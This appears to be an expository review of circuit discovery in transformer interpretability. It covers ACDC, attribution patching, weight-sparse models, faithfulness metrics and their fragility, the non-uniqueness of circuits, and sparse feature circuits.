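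The circuit also helped the researchers predict the model's mistakes. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence contained a third "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, which shows that the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

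Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token and GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong (about 20% by the paper's measure). But the circuit is now well known, and if a language model can recall it from training data, asking the model to rediscover it is a poor test of research skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, lists particular heads, and credits the research to Anthropic instead of Redwood.

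### ACDC and faster searches

Finding the 26 heads took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that several such studies had followed the same three steps: choose a behaviour, prompts and metric; choose a graph; then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step:

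1. Start with a subgraph $H$ that contains the whole graph $G$, and order its nodes from output to input.
2. At the next node, remove one incoming edge by giving it the value it has on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions of $H$ now differ from those of the full model.
4. If the removal increased the difference by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise put it back.
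5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

The difference in step 3 is usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With $H_{\text{new}}$ for the subgraph without the edge, the condition for removal is

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The threshold applies to each removal separately, so it differs from the tolerance in the formal definition. If $\tau$ is 0.01 and the algorithm makes 100 removals that each add 0.005 to the divergence, the final divergence is 0.5. ACDC also handles redundancy badly. If either of two edges is enough, it can remove the first without increasing the divergence, but must then keep the second. Which edge it returns therefore depends on the search order.

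Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that other researchers had already explained. One was the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and ACDC recovered all five types of component in that circuit.

ACDC was worse at finding components that work against the right answer. In the task with Mary and John, it missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, because removing them improves the score. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. The results also varied with the metric and the type of ablation. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC performed poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it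 replaced them with zeros.

ACDC is slow because it tests one edge at a time. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. If corrupting the prompt changes the output of component $i$ from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, the estimated effect of the edge from $i$ to $j$ on the metric $m$ is

$$(a_i' - a_i) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{input}_j}$$

This takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Researchers can then keep the edges with the largest estimates. The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, which is sometimes far from true. For example, a head that gives 99.9% of its attention to one token barely responds to a small change in its query, so the gradient is almost zero, but a large change could move its attention to other tokens.

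In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticise earlier methods for either searching inefficiently or relying on inaccurate approximations. They instead treat the choice of edges as an optimisation problem.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, uses ACDC to explain automated circuit discovery. Much of the newer research changes what the nodes and edges represent rather than how the search works. Some researchers build graphs from learned features. Others work with sparse weights, either by training sparse models or by decomposing existing weights, as in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

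### Knowledge circuits

In the task with Mary and John, a model has to copy a word from the prompt. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same definition to facts that a model has to recall. For example, to continue "The official language of France is", the model must supply information that isn't in the prompt.

A knowledge circuit is a task subgraph whose task is factual recall. Its nodes are attention heads, MLP layers, the input and the output. To find these circuits, Yao and colleagues used the ACDC software with zero ablation and removed an edge if doing so hardly lowered the log-probability of the correct answer. In GPT-2 medium, this gave circuits of 92 to 573 edges for relations such as a country's language or the colour inside a fruit.

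To evaluate a circuit, they measured how often the right answer was among the top ten predicted tokens. On the facts used to build the circuits, the average was 0.98 for the full model and 0.73 for the circuits. On other facts, it was 0.44 for the model and 0.47 for the circuits, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

The model and the circuit have similar averages on those other facts, but their scores differ widely on some kinds of fact. The model scored 0.16 and the circuit 0.75 on a country's language, while the model scored 0.93 and the circuit 0.13 on the colour inside a fruit. Yao and colleagues suggest that a circuit can beat the model because other components add noise. Even if so, a circuit that does much better than the model is as unfaithful, by the standard of Wang and colleagues, as one that does much worse. Yao and colleagues also use "completeness" for what Wang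 and colleagues call faithfulness, a circuit's ability to reproduce the model's behaviour on its own.

### How circuit size depends on the graph

A claim that a circuit contains a certain number of edges means little without a description of the graph. Consider a model with two layers of two heads each and no MLP layers. If each head is one node, the graph has 13 edges:

- five from the embedding, to the four heads and the logits
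- four from the first-layer heads to the second-layer heads
- four from the heads to the logits

If the graph separates each head's query, key and value inputs, the eight edges into heads become 24. The five edges into the logits don't change, so the total is 29 edges.

Suppose a first-layer head affects the answer only by changing the query of one second-layer head. In the first graph, this circuit has four edges: one from the embedding to each head, one from the first head to the second, and one from the second head to the logits. In the second graph, it has seven: three from the embedding to the first head's query, key and value, two from the embedding to the second head's key and value, one from the first head to the second head's query, and one from the second head to the logits. The circuit has more edges in the second graph but makes up a smaller share of it, 24% rather than 31%, although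 the model and the mechanism are the same.

Counting token positions separately can also make a circuit seem smaller. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They report a share of 1.1%, which is also correct, because they count each head at each position as a separate node.

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its 12 MLP layers, so a graph that treats each neuron as a node has thousands of times as many MLP nodes as one that treats each layer as a node. A circuit in the neuron graph can be more precise, because it can include a few neurons from a layer without including the whole layer, but it can also be too large for anyone to understand.

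### Single weights in weight-sparse transformers

At the finest level, each edge is a single weight. In an ordinary model this gives an enormous graph, because almost every neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) dealt with this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training models in which most weights are zero.

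They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. They started with a dense model and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates. Sparsity also makes the stream's axes meaningful, because rotating the stream would fill the matrices with nonzero weights.

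In their graph, a node is one neuron, one coordinate of a query, key or value, or one coordinate of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight. The group wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they used an optimiser to try to reach a target loss with as few nodes as possible. It learned which nodes to keep, while the others stayed fixed at their average over the training data.

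The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction error on the training data. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Gao and colleagues used patching to check their descriptions of the nodes.

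In a circuit for closing lists, one head detects whether a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. A longer list should therefore dilute the signal and cause the model to omit the second closing bracket. The full model made this predicted mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These circuits also come close to satisfying the 2020 definition, since they consist of individual neurons and coordinates joined by weights. But the task still determines which weights to include. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A person who studied only this task would learn nothing about the other 32.

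*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable, a far larger fraction than in dense models, and that a single weight can be part of many circuits.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the most capable systems. In work they describe as preliminary, they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

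The circuits may also be less faithful than they look. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, though less consistently on one of the three tasks. Drori then invented a nonsensical task in which a sentence about a boy should continue with "is" and one about a girl with "when". The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose the right word more than 95% of the time. The equivalent task with "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes.

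In another test, each prompt named one boy and one girl, and the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first name. Many pruned circuits instead chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name, which gives the same answers on those prompts. When both names had the same gender, these circuits failed, although the full model was right 81% of the time. The circuits had met the target on the original prompts by a method the model evidently didn't use.

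Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. He concedes that mean ablation might have been more faithful. He blames the pruning method for these failures and leaves open whether training sparse models is promising.

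## What the tests of a task subgraph establish

A subgraph can reach its target score and still misdescribe the model, as Drori's pronoun circuits did. So when researchers report a task subgraph, it is worth asking whether it meets the criteria for a circuit and whether other subgraphs of the same model meet them equally well.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. An ideal circuit, on their account, does the task as well as the full model, leaves the rest of the model unable to do it, and contains no useless edges. They wrote a strict test for each property:

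- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, compare the circuit's score with the model's. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time. The test tolerates a win rate between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** Ablate the circuit and run what remains. Across prompts, its scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. Many repetitions show how much a presumably useless edge matters. Removing a real edge of the circuit should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals do.

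They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two come from the compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC, so the correct circuits are known. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Proportion of x's | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
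| Induction | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable names in Python docstrings | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed all three tests. The equivalence test is harsh on small but frequent shortfalls, though, because it counts how often the circuit does better than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on 70% of prompts fails, but one that does much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test also calls for some caution, because it means only that the data did not show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

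The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Removing about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit, has little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with random subgraphs. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random subgraphs with 90% of the model's edges. This comparison is easier to pass than it sounds, because a large random subgraph will usually miss some essential edge. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random subgraph would contain all of a 100-edge circuit only about once in 38,000 tries. Still, the result rules out that these circuits are arbitrary pieces of the network.

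One result casts doubt on a common kind of evidence for a circuit, the damage caused by ablating it. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing every activation in the model with its value on a corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This is probably because replacing every activation gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only some mixes computations from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

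### What a faithfulness score depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows that the indirect object circuit's published score of 87% could have been very different if the ablation had been done another way. The paper lists six choices that go into an ablation, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace their values with, and whether to treat token positions separately. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

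Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When the later study ablated edges at the specified token positions, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Taking replacement values from single corrupted prompts instead of an average also lowered them, though with edge ablation this difference was not statistically significant.

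The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 2 and the model's is 2.25, so the circuit recovers 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. On their data, too, computing the percentages first gives substantially higher scores. A few prompts reach tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

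The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. In the compiled model that computes the proportion of x's, one edge carries information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt of the same length therefore has no effect, while replacing it with zero removes the position information, which the model needs. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under ablation with values from other prompts.

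This explains why ACDC seemed to do badly on the compiled models when it used corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues had graded it against the circuit required under zero ablation. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* graded it against the circuit required under corrupted activations, ACDC and two other search methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

A faithfulness score measures something definite, but what it measures depends partly on the ablation. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit for Mary and John should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. To study only how the model picks the right name, researchers should use averages over similar sentences instead. Some choices are mistakes, such as testing a set of edges by ablating nodes.

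That mistake can be large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) took edges common to several circuits for a copying task and measured their accuracy twice, first keeping only the chosen edges (the strict score), then keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one chosen edge (the lenient score). In the largest model tested, the lenient score was 85 percentage points higher, mostly because of edges that had not been chosen. For the indirect object circuit, keeping only the chosen edges had raised the score, so there is no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other.

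### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis when two mistakes in it offset each other. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4, and three components contribute to it directly: A adds 4, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3. A researcher claims that only A matters. Causal scrubbing then replaces B and C with their activations on a random input. These activations affect the logits of names that don't occur in the current prompt, so they contribute nothing to the difference. The logit difference is still 4, so the hypothesis passes.

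Both claims about the unimportant components are wrong. Replacing B alone would lower the score to 1, and replacing C alone would raise it to 7. Testing each claim separately would show this, but the standard procedure tests the hypothesis all at once.

Real models contain components like C, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Leaving them out of an account raises its score, and this gain can hide the loss from its other omissions. This may be why the smaller circuit that Wang and colleagues tested looked more faithful than their full one.

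Errors can also cancel across prompts. For the indirect object circuit, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that faithfulness scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The paper recommends reporting the worst case along with the average, which would reveal this cancellation but would miss the kind in the example with A, B and C if the two errors cancel on every prompt.

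### Benchmarks for circuit discovery

If scores depend so much on method, researchers can compare search algorithms only by fixing everything else. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which standardizes the models, tasks and corrupted prompts. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or an importance score for each component, and the benchmark measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Scoring across sizes avoids rewarding a method for a lucky choice of threshold.

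Methods that estimate effects from gradients and methods that optimise a mask over the graph did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a shared task built on the benchmark later that year, in which combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable were particularly effective improvements.

A good average on the benchmark does not guarantee good circuits on a new task. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a gradient method called EAP-IG had the best average. In their copying experiments, on models with more than 160 million parameters, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy at sizes where ACDC's recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the model's accuracy. It scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which may not form a working path.

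These benchmarks also test only where a circuit is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that they leave explanations of the circuit's components largely untested, and proposes a benchmark for those explanations.

A high score also doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran existing search methods on datasets that mixed two tasks which the model handles by different mechanisms. The methods could return one faithful circuit that combined both mechanisms. The paper proposes grouping prompts that the model seems to process alike, then searching for a circuit in each group. Circuit searches usually skip this step, on the assumption that a human-defined task corresponds to one computation in the model.

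### How many circuits a small network contains

Passing every test doesn't rule out other circuits that would also pass, though researchers tend to call a circuit that passes "the" circuit for the task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics to describe a method of explanation whose own standards allow only one explanation.

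Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. This step is also ambiguous. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", and AND if the threshold is 0.7. Either interpretation can be valid, provided that the neurons in the next layer also have a consistent interpretation. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

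One could instead start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues did this with two candidate algorithms for XOR. For each, they searched for groups of neurons that corresponded to the algorithm's intermediate steps, so that swapping the neurons' values between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 different placements in total.

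The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts overstate the problem for circuit research in one respect, because the 85 circuits only had to be perfectly accurate, a requirement the whole network also meets. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would reject any circuit that omits a redundant route the network uses. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They are more hopeful about stricter causal criteria, which would require a reason for every component left out.

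### Why nobody can check every subgraph

No one could repeat this search on a language model. The graph in which ACDC looked for the greater-than circuit has about 32,000 edges and therefore $2^{32{,}000}$ subsets. An algorithm might not need to check them all, just as a computer can sort a list without trying every order. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of the circuit search are intractable even for networks made only of MLP layers, though some more modest questions can be answered efficiently. Méloux and colleagues take such hardness as a sign that interpretability may have fundamental limits.

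Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, so the problem may still be easy for a particular trained network. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, unless some widely believed assumptions in computer science are false. In practice researchers use shortcuts, which limit what they can claim. ACDC's result, for example, doesn't prove that no smaller circuit exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which would support stronger claims.

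### Different edges, similar performance

Méloux and colleagues concede that their toy networks differ drastically from language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five models from Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. The five models have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should predict "D". The same rule applies to any words, so the researchers could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task.

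They sorted words into four bands by frequency and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition they ran ACDC on three independently generated datasets, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands did look different. In the four larger models, those for rarer words were consistently bigger. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, meaning the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in either circuit. (Two circuits of 100 edges with 54 in common would have this overlap.)

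Two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39 on average, so most of the variation came from rerunning the search on fresh data. The differences between bands therefore don't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To test what the differing edges do, the researchers then started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where the search had found the extra edges and by 73 points on the other bands, so the extra edges helped with copying in general. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

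To check whether the method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used attention for copying and MLP layers for answering from the table. In these models, the circuits for the two rules overlapped much less, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

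This is good evidence that a difference in edges does not by itself show a difference in mechanism. The evidence that all the circuits share one mechanism is less complete. In the largest model, circuits for common words were right only 72% of the time on rare words, while circuits for rare words were right 92% of the time on common ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between bands, and the model's answer changed to match the swap at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the answer may already be present. It shows that later layers use the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about how earlier layers compute it.

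The experiment also doesn't show why the circuits differ. The model may really have several independent routes to the answer, or the search may select different edges among those that hardly matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider their results consistent with both explanations. A smaller version of the experiment, on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, again produced circuits that had different edges but worked on one another's prompts.

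### When two circuits are the same

Whether a model has one circuit or many depends on how researchers count them. They have compared circuits by heads, edges and algorithms, and these comparisons can give different answers.

Heads are the easiest parts of two circuits to compare. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, earlier research found that the circuits for identifying indirect objects and for naming objects' colours share about 78% of their heads in GPT-2 medium. But a shared head need not do the same thing in both circuits. The same paper cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that one head kept its general role in the indirect-object task but carried different signals for different sentence templates.

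Edges are more specific than heads, since the same heads can be connected in different ways. But edges may be too specific. The copying experiment shows that if we compare circuits by their edges, two runs of the same search on the same kind of prompt would usually count as finding different circuits.

An algorithm can stay the same while both heads and edges change. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked several circuits in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the results as showing that individual components fluctuated but the algorithm remained stable. The circuit for indirect objects therefore changed by the first criterion but persisted by the third.

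Of these criteria, only the third makes sense across models, because a head in one model has no default counterpart in another. But it depends on how much detail the researcher chooses to include. "Find the repeated name and output the other one" describes many procedures that differ in their detailed steps. And if one XOR circuit has hundreds of valid interpretations, "the same algorithm" may not refer to anything definite. Showing that a description fits two circuits is weaker than showing that no rival description fits either circuit.

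*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* instead defines a circuit as a set of scores, one for each edge of the graph, so two circuits can be more or less similar without anyone deciding which edges to include. Suppose an edge scores 0.011 on one dataset and 0.009 on another. A search that keeps only edges scoring above 0.010 would include it in the first circuit but not the second, although the two circuits hardly differ on this edge when compared by score.

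Much of the variety in the copying experiment may be of this kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by a separate measure of importance, and most edges specific to one condition fell near or beyond the cutoff, while the edges common to all conditions ranked well inside it.

The drawback of this definition is that every model has a circuit for every task, including tasks it cannot do, because any edge can receive a score. The definition no longer includes the claim that a small part of the model is enough for the behaviour, so researchers have to establish that separately. Circuits in this sense resemble the QK and OV matrices, which exist whether or not they do anything useful. The stability paper uses the scores to compare how a model handles different inputs, and Bayat Makou and colleagues credit it with showing that more stable circuits go with better generalisation. The paper did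 not test whether unstable circuits compute different things.

### Whether a circuit has to be unique

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) and other works question whether a behaviour has a single subgraph to find. Together, the criticisms weaken some findings much more than others. An exact faithfulness percentage means little without the ablation that produced it. Finding a particular edge in one run of a search also means little, because in the larger Pythia models more than half of a circuit's edges were missing from at least one other run on the same band.

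The main components vary less between runs. The edges common to all conditions of the copying task usually reappeared, and they included most of the heads already known to copy repeated sequences. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the runs. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five points.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the model, and several explanations can do that. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in terms of either forces or energy and get the same predictions.

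The comparison with mechanics fits only some cases. Two circuits for XOR predict the same network output, but if each is proposed as the one the network relies on, they predict different results when someone removes a neuron that only one of them contains. An experiment can show which proposal is right, or that the network has both routes and still works when either one is removed.

Whether a circuit needs to be unique depends on its use. Wang and colleagues predicted that a second "Mary" would mislead GPT-2, and they were right whether or not another subgraph would have scored as well. But if someone deletes a circuit to remove an ability from a model, a second circuit that can do the same job would leave the ability in place.

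## Circuits built from learned features and learned weight components

The nodes of a task subgraph are usually heads, layers or neurons, and many of these take part in several unrelated computations. A search can therefore return a faithful circuit that nobody can interpret. To get nodes that are easier to interpret, researchers train a second model that splits the language model's activations into learned features. A few groups instead split the language model's weights into learned components.

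### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reads an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a sum:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how active that learned feature is on this input. The vector $b$ is constant, and the error $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the other terms don't reproduce. Training penalises both large errors and having many features active at once. The autoencoder usually has many more features than $x$ has dimensions, because it is meant to undo superposition. For the toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, an ideal autoencoder would have five features, one for each corner of the pentagon.

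A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each applying a non-linear function, so no fixed weight connects the two features.

A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, again with few active features. Like a neuron, each transcoder feature has an input vector and an output vector. The dot product of an earlier feature's output vector and a later feature's input vector is a fixed number, like the virtual weight between two neurons. But a transcoder replaces the layer instead of describing it, so it may compute the same output by a different method.

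### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built task circuits from autoencoder features in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used a separate autoencoder for each attention layer, each MLP layer and each point in the residual stream. The sum above is exact when it includes the error, so they could treat every feature at every token position as a node in the model's own computation, and add each error as a further node. This keeps the graph equivalent to the original model, but each error node is an entire vector that nobody can interpret.

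They score a node by the effect of patching its value from one prompt, such as "The teachers", into a run on a clean prompt, "The teacher". The effect is measured on the metric $m$, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and estimated from gradients. Ordinary attribution patching, which takes the gradient at the clean value, was accurate for most nodes but gave estimates that were too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the clean and patched values, which takes more compute but accounts for some curvature in the metric.

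For edges, they use an analogous linear approximation. In the simplest case, the chain rule gives the effect of an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ as

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose patching raises $u$ by 2, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises the metric by 0.3. The estimated effect of the edge is then $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. The circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose average effects exceed chosen thresholds.

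They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the full model's score it recovered, with the score when every node was ablated counted as zero. Feature circuits needed about 100 nodes to explain most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half. Ablating a few features destroyed the model's performance, while the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

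These comparisons somewhat favour the features, because feature circuits can include error nodes, each of which can carry far more information than a neuron. When the researchers removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance fell sharply. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

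The circuits for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees" were kept small enough to label by hand. In Pythia, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and immediately promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause ("that the teacher sees") ends and help move the subject's number to that point. Gemma has additional features that keep track of the subject's number until the end of the noun phrase. The circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, but both have a faithfulness of only 0.21, and the circuits that explain most of the behaviour are larger.

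### Editing a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to remove a bias. They trained a classifier on each model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Someone then read through the features in each classifier's circuit and marked 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma as irrelevant to profession. The researchers set these features to zero and, in a further step, retrained the final layer on the same biased data.

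The table shows accuracy (in %) on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. A gender score near 50 means the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Pythia, features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Pythia, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Gemma, original | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
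| Gemma, features removed | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma, then retrained | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |

The retrained classifiers predicted profession about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, which scored 93.0% and 95.0%. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. Neurons could not replace the features, because hardly any were interpretable enough for a person to judge.

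This is unusually practical evidence that people can understand the features well enough to act on them. But it supports the nodes more than the circuit, because the edit deletes features without using the edges between them.

In a last experiment, the group sorted a large body of text into clusters of similar predictions and computed a circuit for each cluster. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone choosing a task. One cluster consisted of places where the next word is "to", as in "asked to". Its circuit combined two mechanisms, one for words that can take an infinitive and one for the objects of verbs or prepositions.

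### Replacement models

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain one prompt at a time instead of a whole task. They work at Anthropic, and they studied a small 18-layer model and the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method begins with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, $\ell'$, and can contribute to the output of the MLP layer there and every later one:

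$$a^{\ell'} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'}\, x^{\ell'}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of MLP layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

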